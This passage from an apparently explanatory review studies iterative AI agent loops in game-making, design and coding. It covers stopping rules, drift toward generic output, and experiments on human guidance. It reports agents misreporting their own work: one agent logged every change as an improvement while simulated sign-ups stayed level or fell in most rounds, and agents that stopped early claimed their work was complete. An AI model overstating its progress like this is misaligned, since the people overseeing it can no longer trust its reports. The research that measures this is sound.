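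The graph analysis produced 340 candidates from 6,549 projects, and the language model cut them to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the total projects. When they checked the alerts from two other methods, they found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, so the true number is higher. They confirmed the failures by reading code, which shows that a loop could run on but not how often it does. Most of the failures involved retries, tool calls or conversations between agents that had no limit.

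A counter that covers the whole repeating path would fix these faults without anyone having to judge the work. But IAL-Scan excludes loops that keep working without making progress, because they can't be detected from the code alone. An agent that recoloured the same menu 200 times under a limit of 200 rounds would pass the scan.

### Stopping after handing something in

The best evidence on premature stopping comes from programming, where software can score every version. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded runs from two benchmarks that give agents hours to improve a piece of work. On AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks, the agent chose to stop in 66% of 665 runs, and half of those stops came before it had used a third of its time. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77% of 1,517 runs ended early, although the records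 don't show why.

The agents tended to stop just after submitting a version, whether or not it was an improvement. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. Most agents that stopped said the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only a tenth of the runs.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much the agents could have gained by continuing. For each agent that stopped, they found other attempts by the same model at the same task that had similar scores at that point and kept going. By the deadline, those attempts had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. They may have been more promising in ways the scores didn't capture, so their gains may differ from what the stopped agents would have achieved. The results are still strong evidence that many agents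 stopped too soon.

Starting a fresh attempt whenever an agent quit with time left, and keeping the best result from all the attempts, raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Delivering the last attempt instead of the best one scored about eight points below a single run.

GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its own AutoLab runs and GLM-5.2 ended 38% of its, so a developer who changes models may need to change the stopping rule too.

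In game-making, the first version that plays from start to finish is a natural one to submit. Play2Code's playtester stopped most runs at about that point, although students still found useful repairs in later rounds.

### When every round looks like progress

An agent that thinks each change is an improvement has no reason to stop until it runs out of ideas or money. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how wrong such beliefs can be. They gave an agent a website and asked it to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors signed up, based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent had no access to the simulator.

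One experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's change: the agent's own report, the verdict of a stronger model, and whether simulated sign-ups rose. Each method was tested in three runs of six rounds, for 54 rounds in total. The agent reported an improvement in every round, but simulated sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

In one run that relied on the agent's report, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing two steps, rewriting the page and then dropping a verification step. It next added a user count, an email box and a named testimonial. Each is standard advice for this kind of page, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

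The stronger judge read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that made the page heavier. It accepted nine changes, four of which lowered sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight changes that raised them. In one case it approved a styled banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could tell that the page had become larger, but nothing it read showed how much the simulated visitors disliked large pages, so a more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

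Park and Choi confirmed this explanation with a second task, in which success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. The agent's own report was still useless, because half of the changes it presented as improvements had no effect on whether the requirements were met.

Three runs of each kind with one agent can't show how large the effect usually is, and Park and Choi say that its size depends on how they set up the simulated visitors. The simulator also used a narrow standard. When the agent removed the verification step, the simulator counted the change as an improvement. The judge objected that the site would collect unverified sign-ups, which would be a sensible concern for a real website.

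Creative work resembles both tasks. A judge can detect that a title screen is cluttered, much as it could count the steps in the second task. But whether the screen suits the game its designer has in mind may depend on something she never wrote down, and then the judge has the same problem it had with the simulated visitors. The usual remedy is to measure the result outside the loop, but the only way to measure the screen against her intention is to show it to her.

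Accepting only measured gains would also cause trouble in creative work because, as Park and Choi note, this rule blocks any route that gets worse before it gets better. When the Anthropic engineer's agent scrapped its museum page to build a gallery, a half-built gallery would probably have scored below the polished page it replaced.

### The Ralph Wiggum loop and its supervisor

When an agent gives up early, programmers can simply keep sending it back to work. The best-known way to do this is Geoffrey Huntley's Ralph Wiggum loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, which feeds errors back to the agent until the program works. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes it as a script that repeats one prompt. Each turn begins with an empty conversation, and the agent learns what has happened from files left by earlier turns.

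A loop that ends when the checks pass will stop at the first acceptable version, which is often much worse than a good one. *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) tested a variant in which the agent could finish only when it was confident that no meaningful improvement was left and its design passed the checks.

Their task was to design a battery pack from standard cylindrical cells. The pack had to supply 400 volts and 48 amps, store at least 50 ampere-hours, stay at or below 60°C and fit in a box one metre square and 25 centimetres high. Within those limits, more capacity was better. All three versions of the loop used Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran 30 times and allowed up to 30 designs per run.

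The plain version received only the results of the checks. The self-monitoring version also received a summary of its progress and had to decide whether it was improving, stalling or getting worse, what was limiting the design, and what to try instead. In the supervised version, a second agent made this assessment and suggested a strategy.

| Version of the loop | Average capacity (Ah) | Median capacity (Ah) | Average number of designs |
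|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 62.5 | 9.1 |
| Self-monitoring | 106.1 | 100.0 | 9.1 |
| Supervised | 141.2 | 160.0 | 9.4 |

The best design from any run stored 192.5 ampere-hours. The plain agent was therefore typically confident that it had finished when its battery stored little more than a third of that. Requiring confidence did little to prevent early stopping, because the agent became confident too easily.

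The supervised agent did better with almost the same number of designs, so the supervisor's main effect was on what the agent tried. When a pack overheated, the plain agent tended to move the cells further apart, which left room for fewer of them. The supervised agent more often added cells in parallel. The heat in each cell is

Q = I²R,

where I is the current through the cell and R its resistance. Doubling the number of cells that share the current halves I, so each cell produces a quarter of the heat, and the pack also stores twice as much. Sending the plain agent back for another ten designs might only have produced ten more attempts at spacing.

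Xu and colleagues tested one model on one problem. They measured resource use by the number of designs, which leaves out the supervisor's own use of the model. The supervisor was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show what a person would have added. Above all, an illustrator can't judge how much better a poster could be by comparing it with a number anyone can calculate, such as the battery's capacity of 192.5 ampere-hours.

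### What the practical rules catch

Macedo recommends that a loop record whether it ended because it succeeded, found nothing to do, was blocked, stalled or ran out of budget, and that it never count running out of budget as success. Of 50 published loops he examined, 74% named their end states. Someone who receives a game marked "finished" may simply accept it, so a label such as "stopped at the limit" lets her know to check the game first.

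The simplest rule is a round limit. It always works if it covers the outer loop, but it treats an easy poster and a difficult film alike. A generous limit isn't harmless either, because revision can damage work. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) gives a formula for repeated repair. If Q is the share of works that are sound, α the chance that a round repairs a faulty one and β the chance that it damages a sound one, then after another round the share is

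Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Suppose 90 of 100 game levels work, and each round of revision repairs 30% of the broken levels and breaks 10% of the working ones. The next round repairs three levels and breaks nine, so the number that work falls to 84. With further rounds, it keeps falling towards 75. Saving the best version of each level prevents this loss, provided there is a way to tell which version is best.

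A budget limit caps the money, time or tokens (the pieces of text by which model providers charge) that an agent can use. It suits creative work better than a round limit when rounds use different amounts, such as when one changes a caption and the next regenerates a minute of video. The developer should enforce it in the surrounding software, since few agents check how much time has passed. Hou and colleagues also advise limiting retries and the size of the stored conversation.

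A repeated-output test stops the loop when new versions are nearly the same as old ones. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried this with one agent that wrote answers to factual questions and another that criticised them. The test represents each draft as an arrow, as the dual encoder did for pictures and titles, and measures the distance between consecutive drafts as

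d = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The loop ends when d is below 0.06 twice in a row. For one question, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft instead of continuing to the limit of six.

Across 60 questions, this stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed limit of three rounds saved 53%, also with no detectable loss, and accepting the first draft saved 86%. Further drafts weren't helping the small model that Shrivastava used, so almost any rule that stopped sooner looked good. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because every run went all six rounds.

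Similarity is also a poor guide to progress in creative work. Moving one wall can make an unwinnable level winnable while barely changing the picture. An agent that alternates between two layouts will pass the test forever unless the software also compares each version with earlier ones. A text can stop changing without being good. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting produces large changes at first and soon settles into small fluctuations, and it suggests stopping there. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid rewrites that change little, but the writer may still want a different story.

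A no-progress test ends the loop, or calls for help, after several rounds without a new best version. RSIGame's limit of three failed comparisons is one example. The test is never triggered if the judge accepts every change, as the agent did with its own website. If the judge is too strict, the test can end a run that is going well. A judge that wrongly rejected three in eight improvements would reject three in a row about 5% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent.

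The remaining rule is to hand the work to a person. Macedo considers goals that rest purely on judgement, such as writing a novel worthy of a Nobel prize, unsuitable for loops because no reproducible check can end them. That is too strict. A loop can usefully draft and revise the novel for a limited number of rounds, much as the Anthropic engineer's design loop did with web pages, but a person should decide whether the result succeeds.

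### A plateau before a late gain

Suppose an automated judge scores ten successive versions of a game at 50, 60, 66, 70, 69, 70, 68, 70, 69 and 82. A no-progress rule stops the loop after five rounds in a row without a new best. Rounds 5 to 9 all fail to beat 70, so the loop ends after round 9 and delivers the version from round 4. Round 10 would have scored 12 points higher. The museum website followed a similar course.

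Waiting for six failures instead of five would have caught this gain, but it would also have affected every other game. Suppose a studio makes 100 games that all stall after round 4, and ten of them gain 12 points in round 10 and then stall again. Waiting for five failures takes nine rounds a game, or 900 in total. Waiting for six takes ten rounds for each of 90 games and 16 for each of the other ten, or 1,060 in total. The extra 160 rounds add 120 points, or about 1.3 rounds a point. If only one game in 100 improves in round 10, the studio runs 106 extra rounds to gain 12 points, or nearly nine rounds a point.

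No setting is therefore right for all work, and a plateau doesn't reveal which kind of game the studio has. Zheng and colleagues explain what the rule leaves out. Let p be the chance that the next round produces a new best, s the expected size of the gain and c the cost of a round, measured in points. Another round is worth paying for whenever

p × s > c.

If p is 0.1 and c is 1, the agent should continue when it expects a gain of 20 points, but not when it expects a gain of 2.

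In the recorded runs, a long spell without improvement lowered p but didn't help to predict s. The best predictor of s was headroom, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other runs reached on the same task. Two runs by the same model had gone equally long without a new best, so a no-progress rule would have stopped both. The run with a score of 65 later gained 22.7 points, while the one with 91 gained 1. Zheng and colleagues stopped runs according to headroom and time elapsed, and gained between five and six points over the best simpler rules at half the full time budget.

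They measured headroom against other models' scores on the same task. A studio that has made 50 similar puzzle games could do something comparable if it trusts its scores. A film unlike any other has no earlier scores to compare against, so somebody who can imagine a better version has to estimate the headroom.

Counters can prevent unlimited spending and endless retries, comparison with earlier versions can catch repetition, and automated checks can stop an agent from handing over a game that doesn't load. But a person has to decide whether the current version is good enough, whether a stalled idea deserves another attempt, and whether a change that lowers the score is the start of something better. The counters should run all the time, but the person can usually make these decisions when the loop pauses.

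### Whether people would stop better

It is unclear whether people are good at judging when to stop. None of these experiments asked a creator to predict how much further rounds would improve her work, and she may stop too early from boredom or continue because she has already put so much into it. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the gains from self-revision shrink with each round while the cost rises steadily, and that stopping at a threshold tuned to this pattern works better than running a fixed number of rounds. If creative work usually follows the same pattern, a simple rule might do as well as a person.

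In a good test, professional game designers, illustrators and writers would commission several hundred works from agents. The software would record when each agent tried to stop, but keep it working for 40 rounds and save every version. At several points, including the agent's attempted stop, the creator would look at the best version so far and say whether she would pay for five more rounds. She would later compare that version with the best of the next five, without knowing which was newer. The researchers could then apply every stopping rule to the same saved versions and see which gave creators the most improvement for their money. They should also start some works over when the agent tries to stop, since a fresh attempt may be a better use of the remaining rounds.

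If the creators predicted late gains no better than a round limit did, a studio could use the limit to decide when to stop and ask the creators only to choose among the saved versions. If the creators predicted late gains well, the best time to call them in would be when the agent first reports that it has finished.

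## Do unattended loops drift towards generic work?

Critics of unattended loops expect the work to become more generic, because a model that keeps building on its own output has many chances to replace an unusual detail with a common one. A creator who first looks at the work when the agent reports that it has finished may find it polished but familiar.

Studies of this drift measure different things. Separate runs that start differently but end up resembling one another are better evidence of generic work than a single run that moves away from its starting point or settles so that each version closely resembles the last. A single run could do both and still produce a picture unlike any other.

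### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

In an experiment published in January 2026, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau linked two models in a loop. One model made a picture from a text prompt, the other described the picture, and the first used that description to make the next picture. They ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven randomness settings.

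The runs ended in just 12 recurring motifs, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and cities at night. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that neither more varied prompts nor more randomness prevented this. Other pairs of models converged too. In runs of a thousand rounds, a picture that had seemed settled sometimes changed into a different scene, but usually an equally familiar one.

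The likely cause is that only the description passes from one picture to the next. Suppose a picture shows a tired clown waiting for a night bus. If the description includes a man at a bus stop but not his costume, the generator draws an ordinary man, and later rounds cannot recover the clown. The generator also has to fill in whatever the description leaves open, and it tends to add common things, such as wet streets and neon signs. After enough rounds, the picture consists mostly of these additions.

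### What other picture loops found

Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had already tried a similar loop in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*. GPT-4o described each picture, and DALL-E 3 drew a new one from the description. They started from 60 photographs of everyday subjects such as trains, apples and fire hydrants, and followed each run for 40 pictures. In one run, a child playing with a frisbee on a beach had become a crowd of robed figures under a glowing mandala by the nineteenth new picture. Across all runs, 68% of pictures still contained the original subject after ten rounds, and 40% at the end.

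Their results match the later experiment's finding that the loop loses its subject, but not its finding that the loop settles. A run typically produced similar pictures for about six rounds and then moved on to different ones. Runs that began with different photographs were no more alike at the end than at the start.

Hintze and his co-authors' longer runs may explain some of the difference, and so may the measure of similarity. Conde and colleagues' visual measure gave two nearly identical bathrooms a similarity of only 0.51, where 1 means identical, so it could easily fail to show that two runs had both arrived at cathedrals. (One of their runs did spend most of its second half on churches.) But they also found no convergence in the wording of the descriptions, so the measure probably isn't the whole explanation.

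Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, ran short loops in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew people and LLaVA-Next described them. Consecutive descriptions usually had a similarity above 0.8, and most consecutive pictures were above 0.75 from the second round. The researchers conclude that the loop stabilises quickly. These scores are weak evidence of that, because small changes between rounds can add up to a large one, and the runs that started from text lasted only five rounds. The instructions also told LLaVA-Next to concentrate on the person's activity or emotion, which would have kept part of each picture steady.

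In a larger experiment in the same paper, Dogan and colleagues put thousands of photographs through the loop once. The people in the new pictures tended to be younger than those in the originals, and in pictures of emotions they more often looked female. LLaVA-Next also estimated the ages in the new pictures, so some of the age shift may be its own error. Still, this result is more worrying than the smaller experiment's for anyone who plans to check an agent's work late, because it suggests that a model can start replacing specific details with its defaults in the first round.

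### From a picture loop to a creative agent

All of these experiments used models released by 2024, and better models should lose fewer details in each description. A creative agent also usually has a goal, a memory and a critic, which the picture loops lacked.

An agent that is building a platform game receives the original request in every round, so the game can't drift to an unrelated subject such as a lighthouse. But the request only prevents drift in the details it specifies. If the designer doesn't specify a setting, the model has to choose one, much as the image generator had to invent a street for the man at the bus stop. Memory helps the agent restore something lost in a revision, provided the agent notices the loss. A critic can make the work more or less generic. The Anthropic engineer's evaluator marked down familiar signs of AI design, whereas a judge trained on average taste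 may reward them.

The instruction inside the loop also matters. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, compared two instructions given repeatedly to the same model. Paraphrasing made successive texts more and more alike, while negation kept producing new ones. An agent told to polish the current version is closer to the paraphrasing loop.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily make the work less generic. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that having several agents discuss one another's answers improves quality but makes the final works from separate runs more alike. It suggests giving each agent a different way of thinking and letting it read only the answers least like its own.

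Revision may not be the main cause of sameness. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), AI-written stories were much more alike than people's before anyone revised them. Their diversity rose slightly, by 0.024, over two revisions by AI, while the diversity of stories that people wrote and revised fell by 0.11. Two revisions are far fewer than 100 rounds, but they show that a loop can start with generic work and barely change it, in which case stopping earlier wouldn't help.

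Agents in regular use seem to narrow over time. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. People had set these agents up with goals and source material, but each agent's output still became less varied over the weeks. The agents also became slightly more like one another, although a minority stayed highly distinctive. They wrote streams of posts instead of revising one work, so the study doesn't directly test a creative loop, but it does show that having a goal and a human user isn't enough to prevent narrowing.

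The picture loops therefore show what repeated description and redrawing can do when nothing holds the work to its purpose, but they are poor evidence that a game-making agent will arrive at a stock scene after 100 rounds. The agent is more likely to begin with a conventional idea and spend the night improving it.

### An algorithm that looks for unlikely combinations

If the problem is a conventional starting idea, software might be able to supply a better one. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that looks for ideas that fit together but that artists seldom combine. It uses a vocabulary of 3,500 concepts, such as "machinery" or "hunter", and WikiArt, a large online art collection. Software labelled each artwork with the ten concepts closest to it.

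The sampler uses two small language models. The coherence model learned which concepts occur together in single artworks. The context model learned which concepts occur in the same artist's work, even in different pictures. The sampler favours combinations of concepts that could plausibly appear together in one artwork but rarely appear in the same artist's work.

The coherence model first proposes 256 combinations, and both models rank them, with rank 1 the most likely. The sampler then gives each combination the score

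S = (1 − β)(256 − C) − β(256 − T),

where C is its rank for coherence, T is its rank for typicality, and β is 0.85. Suppose two combinations both rank tenth for coherence, but one ranks 20th for typicality and the other 200th. The first scores about −164 and the second about −11, so the sampler prefers the second. With β this high, unfamiliarity counts far more than coherence in the final choice. The method relies on the coherence model to have proposed sensible combinations in the first place.

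Artiles and colleagues built an art agent around the sampler. In each round, the sampler adds a concept to a pool, GPT-4o picks some concepts from the pool and writes a prompt, and an image generator makes the picture. The agent scores each picture by how little it resembles anything earlier in the run, and drops concepts that repeatedly fail to produce something new. Unlike the picture loops, the agent has a memory and a critic that rewards novelty.

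Sixteen art students then took the sampler's place, each choosing new concepts from the same vocabulary for ten rounds. GPT-4o and the image generator did the rest, so the students acted more as curators than as artists. The sampler, GPT-4o and a random selector each produced a matching set of 160 pictures from the same starting concepts. Without knowing how the concepts had been chosen, 50 people compared pairs of pictures for originality and another 50 compared them for harmony.

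| Who chose the concepts | Originality score | Harmony score |
|---|---|---|
| Art students | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Cultural Alien Sampler | 0.050 | 0.147 |
| GPT-4o | 0.018 | Significantly lower than both |

The sampler did about as well as the students on both measures. According to the paper's abstract, it outperformed GPT-4o, but only the difference in harmony was statistically significant. The gap in originality was tiny. If the scores use the usual logarithmic scale, viewers would judge the sampler's picture more original than GPT-4o's about 51% of the time.

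The advantage was clearer when Artiles and colleagues compared whole runs. On average, 59% of the concepts GPT-4o chose in one run also appeared in its other runs, rising to 74% when it could use any concept. The students and the sampler repeated themselves much less. In runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4o without the list had nearly stopped producing anything new by round 25, while the sampler continued until about round 100. Giving GPT-4o the list delayed that point to round 40, so even a plain list of words from outside the model helped.

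This is good evidence that software can keep a loop moving without a person, but weaker evidence that the sampler can replace an artist. The students couldn't add a concept of their own, rewrite a prompt or reject a picture, and they took no part in the 200-round runs. A director may also have no use for an unfamiliar combination unrelated to her film. The sampler could offer her 20 strange settings for a chase, but she would still have to recognise the one she wanted.

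### People who settle too early

People can also make a loop converge too soon. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out that human groups tend to lose variety as they refine solutions that already work. Design researchers use the term "design fixation" for a similar problem in individuals, in which a designer unknowingly lets earlier examples or assumptions limit her to a small range of possibilities.

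*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with nine students who had taken a ten-week course in making music with AI. The students had little or no experience of music production, and each team released three songs. AI gave them ideas so quickly that they mostly skipped the usual period of learning and research. For some groups, the first AI output shaped "70 or 80 %" of the song.

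The students had little knowledge to judge by, so they often chose by instinct. One liked the fifth version of a beat so much that the team never listened to a sixth or seventh. Another thought AI could make people throw away ideas that would have been good with more development. But other students threw out most of what AI gave them, and one group generated about 50 melodies before choosing. The course had a deadline and no comparison group without AI, so Fu and colleagues' interviews can't show how much AI contributed to students settling early.

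Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, watched ten novice designers use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to design office chairs. Most brought their own ideas, but nearly all copied ChatGPT's text into Midjourney unchanged. Only two edited the prompts themselves. One had asked for a chair inspired by clouds, meaning something soft and cosy, but ChatGPT kept returning to sleek technology offices, apparently because it associated the word with cloud computing.

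The resulting 96 designs varied less in shape, colour and texture than 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design competition. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the AI tools because it compares novices working for half an hour with award-winning professionals. The designers' behaviour is more informative. They were present throughout, and most noticed that the tools' output was repetitive, but they seldom changed the text that determined what the chair would be. One of the more experienced designers rejected all of ChatGPT's proposals and developed his own.

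### Exploring before refining

If people settle on the first finished picture they see, a system could delay that picture until they have considered some alternatives. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes HAICo, an image-making system built to do this. Someone who wants a poster about using phones less first sees a grid of short idea cards drawn from distant fields such as mythology, history and internet culture. She can edit the cards, ask for more or write her own, and the system makes a full picture only when she picks one.

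She refines the work in a separate mode. If she asks for the background students to do something more fun, HAICo turns the request into named settings with several options for each. She chooses among the options before HAICo makes the next version, and she can return to the idea cards at any time.

Twenty-four people each had one session with HAICo and one with ChatGPT, both running the same underlying models, and saved the posters they considered ready to print. Five raters gave the HAICo posters an average of 3.22 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.41 for the ChatGPT posters. Each person's HAICo posters also differed more from one another, with a diversity score of 0.48 against 0.36. The HAICo and ChatGPT posters did not differ significantly in usefulness.

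The participants explored more ideas with HAICo, an average of 2.88 compared with 2.04, and needed about half as many refinement prompts per idea. That fits the theory that people settle less quickly when exploration comes first. But the two systems differ in many ways, and Wen and colleagues say their study tests the whole approach rather than its separate parts. None of the participants had formal training in art or design. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study. They didn't know which system had made each poster, but they may have recognised HAICo's style of idea.

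Some of the gain probably came from the model's instructions. When the researchers reran the participants' opening prompts on GPT-5, asking it to connect remote fields produced more varied ideas than asking it to be creative and diverse. Testing a version of HAICo that picks its own card would show how much the person's choice adds to the better list.

### When everyone uses the same agent

A poster may be new to its maker and still resemble thousands of others. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied what happens to the variety of a whole population's work as more people use the same agent. They define collective diversity as the average difference between two works chosen at random. If a share x of people use the agent, it equals

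(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where H is the average difference between two works made without the agent, A is the difference between two made with it, and M is the difference between one of each.

Suppose H and M are both 0.6 and A is 0.4. Diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.55 when half the population uses the agent, and to 0.4 when everybody does. The second half of adopters therefore reduces diversity three times as much as the first. If M is instead 0.8, because works made with the agent are very different from those made without it, diversity rises to 0.65 at the halfway point before falling to 0.4. An agent can therefore increase diversity while few people use it but reduce it once most people do.

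The researchers measured these differences with short stories and imaginative scientific hypotheses. For each task, they collected 50 works under each of 11 ways of dividing the job between a person and an agent. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining them, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing them. Three sample answers from the agent all involved dark matter.

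Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the agent's answer. It held up best when the agent suggested ideas and people wrote the final text. At full adoption, that arrangement produced more varied hypotheses than people working alone did, and only slightly less varied stories. When people supplied the ideas and the agent wrote the text, both the hypotheses and the stories were less varied.

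This result casts doubt on the idea that a brief protects variety, since a brief leaves the execution to the agent. However, these works were only a few sentences long, and a designer can't write a whole game by hand after reading the agent's suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues also found that an agent drawing on five models and many personas preserved more variety in most arrangements, and a studio could adopt that approach more easily. They simulated adoption by mixing works from the different arrangements, so people who choose for themselves when to use an agent might produce a different pattern.

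After repeated rounds, groups that mix people and AI may end up with more varied work than groups of only people or only AI. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks in which participants passed on and rewrote one another's stories. AI-only networks had the most diverse stories on average, but mixed networks gained the most diversity over time and were the most diverse by the end. A person may therefore be most useful for variety in the later rounds, even when AI provides plenty of it at the start.

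### What the person has to do

A person's presence does little by itself to keep work varied. The chair designers handled all the text that passed between their two tools but mostly left it unchanged. On Moltbook, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53 to find out why some agents stayed novel. Users who intervened more often didn't necessarily have more novel agents. Users of less novel agents had also noticed the repetition but cared less about avoiding it.

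When agents' output stayed varied, their users had given them a wide range of unusual material and changed it when the output narrowed. The agents that differed most from the others tended to have material from their users' own lives and particular interests. These are associations in a small group of enthusiasts, and people who value novelty may differ in other ways that affect their agents. But the associations fit the results from HAICo, where people compared several directions before committing to one, and from the art agent, where concepts from outside the language model reduced repetition.

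The evidence therefore favours having the person bring in material that the model wouldn't have produced, compare several directions early, and change the material when the work becomes repetitive. An approval gate requires none of this, so a creator could reject every bad version of a conventional game and still finish with a conventional game.

None of these studies separately varied whether a person was present and what that person did. A test could do so with 20 commissions for posters, stories and small games, each carried out ten times under five arrangements. In the first, the agent would work alone for 40 rounds. In the second, a professional would approve or reject every version. In the third, a professional would spend the same amount of time supplying material, choosing among early directions and replacing the material when versions began to look alike. In the fourth, an algorithm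 such as the Cultural Alien Sampler would do those tasks instead. In the fifth, professionals would work without AI. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues that only a human baseline can show whether AI adds to the sameness that people produce anyway.

The researchers would save every version and compare it with the start of its run, with the previous version and with other works for the same commission. Viewers who didn't know which arrangement had produced each work would rate its quality and originality, and whoever set the commission would judge how well it fitted. If works made with a person's approval were as alike as those the agent made alone, while works from the third arrangement were more varied and no lower in quality, the person's task would matter more than their presence. If the algorithm did as well as the third arrangement, a studio could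 leave variety to software and ask the creator only which of the results she wanted.

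## What controlled comparisons show about human guidance

To test whether a person's guidance improves an agent's work, researchers need to start several branches from identical copies of that work. In one branch the agent continues alone, in another it follows a model's guidance, and in a third it follows a person's. Each branch needs the same agent, number of rounds and budget, since extra rounds alone can improve a game. The model-guided branch is needed because a stalled agent may benefit from any new direction, whether or not it comes from a person. People should then rate the results without knowing which branch each came from.

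The test also needs enough works. When Wu and colleagues restarted the fighting game *Alley Brawlers*, the branch with a person's brief finished two points ahead of the branch with no brief. Their comparison of RSIGame with Play2Code gives an idea of how many games it would take to confirm a difference of that size. Across 140 games built in Godot from GPT-5.5's first versions, RSIGame led by 13.8 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 16.7. An interval that wide means that the lead varied from game to game with a standard deviation, σ, of about 17.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

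n = (2.8σ/δ)²

games. If guided and unguided branches vary as much as these two systems did, a five-point benefit would take about 95 games to detect and a two-point benefit about 590. Two branches of the same agent may vary less, which would lower both numbers, but six games are far too few for an effect this small.

The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. Wu and colleagues had two models score the same recordings of 40 games. The judges agreed on whether RSIGame had improved the game in 37 cases, but their scores correlated at only 0.64. Judges like these can agree that a game has improved a lot and still disagree about which of two similar branches is better.

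### A person and a model directing the same drawings

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, came closest to meeting these conditions. In vibe coding, a person describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and a model writes the code. Here the code was SVG, a language that builds pictures from shapes, and the aim was to match a reference picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe.

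In each round, a selector chose the better of the two latest versions and an instructor wrote what to change. GPT-5 then rewrote the code. People filled both roles in one arm and GPT-5 filled both in the other. Each arm had three 15-round runs for each of ten animals. A separate group of people rated how closely the drawings matched their targets.

The human-led and model-led drawings started with similar scores. Over the rounds, the human-led drawings improved and the model-led ones got worse. By the last round, the human-led drawings scored 1.01 points higher, a Cohen's d of 1.49. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Ten people who each worked through whole runs alone did about as well as those who took turns, so the advantage didn't depend on pooling several people's ideas.

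People's instructions averaged 18 words and mostly said what to change. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the animal in detail, down to its fur or tongue. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, because the shorter instructions were still mainly descriptions.

The main comparison put GPT-5 at a disadvantage because it directed the work by reading the code, while people looked at the picture. When Hu, Marjieh and colleagues showed GPT-5 the picture instead, the gap shrank to 0.59 points and the drawings stopped getting worse but didn't improve. With Claude Opus 4.5 as director, the gap was 0.45 points. These models all date from 2025, so the experiment is better evidence that human guidance can matter than it is a measure of how far people lead today's models.

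When people wrote the instructions, GPT-5 could do the work of comparing versions and selecting one. Over the last three rounds, drawings averaged about 2.7 points when people did both jobs and 1.7 when GPT-5 did both. With people instructing and GPT-5 selecting, the average was 2.9, not significantly different from the all-human arm. With GPT-5 instructing and people selecting, it was 2.3. The selection step was still needed, since removing it from the all-human arm lowered that arm's average to 2.3.

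An approval gate has a person select results, which is less valuable than writing the instructions. Selection can still prevent a good deal of damage. When GPT-5 wrote the instructions, human selection raised the average from 1.7 to 2.3. But if a person has time for only one of these jobs, this experiment suggests they should say what to change and let a model pick the better result.

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues also assigned each round at random to a person or GPT-5. The average was 2.23 when people directed 75% of the rounds, 2.02 at 50% and 1.85 at 25%. Giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds therefore removed nearly half of the human advantage. This result may not apply to asking a person for an occasional brief, because a brief stays in force over many rounds, whereas here GPT-5 could change direction as soon as its turn came.

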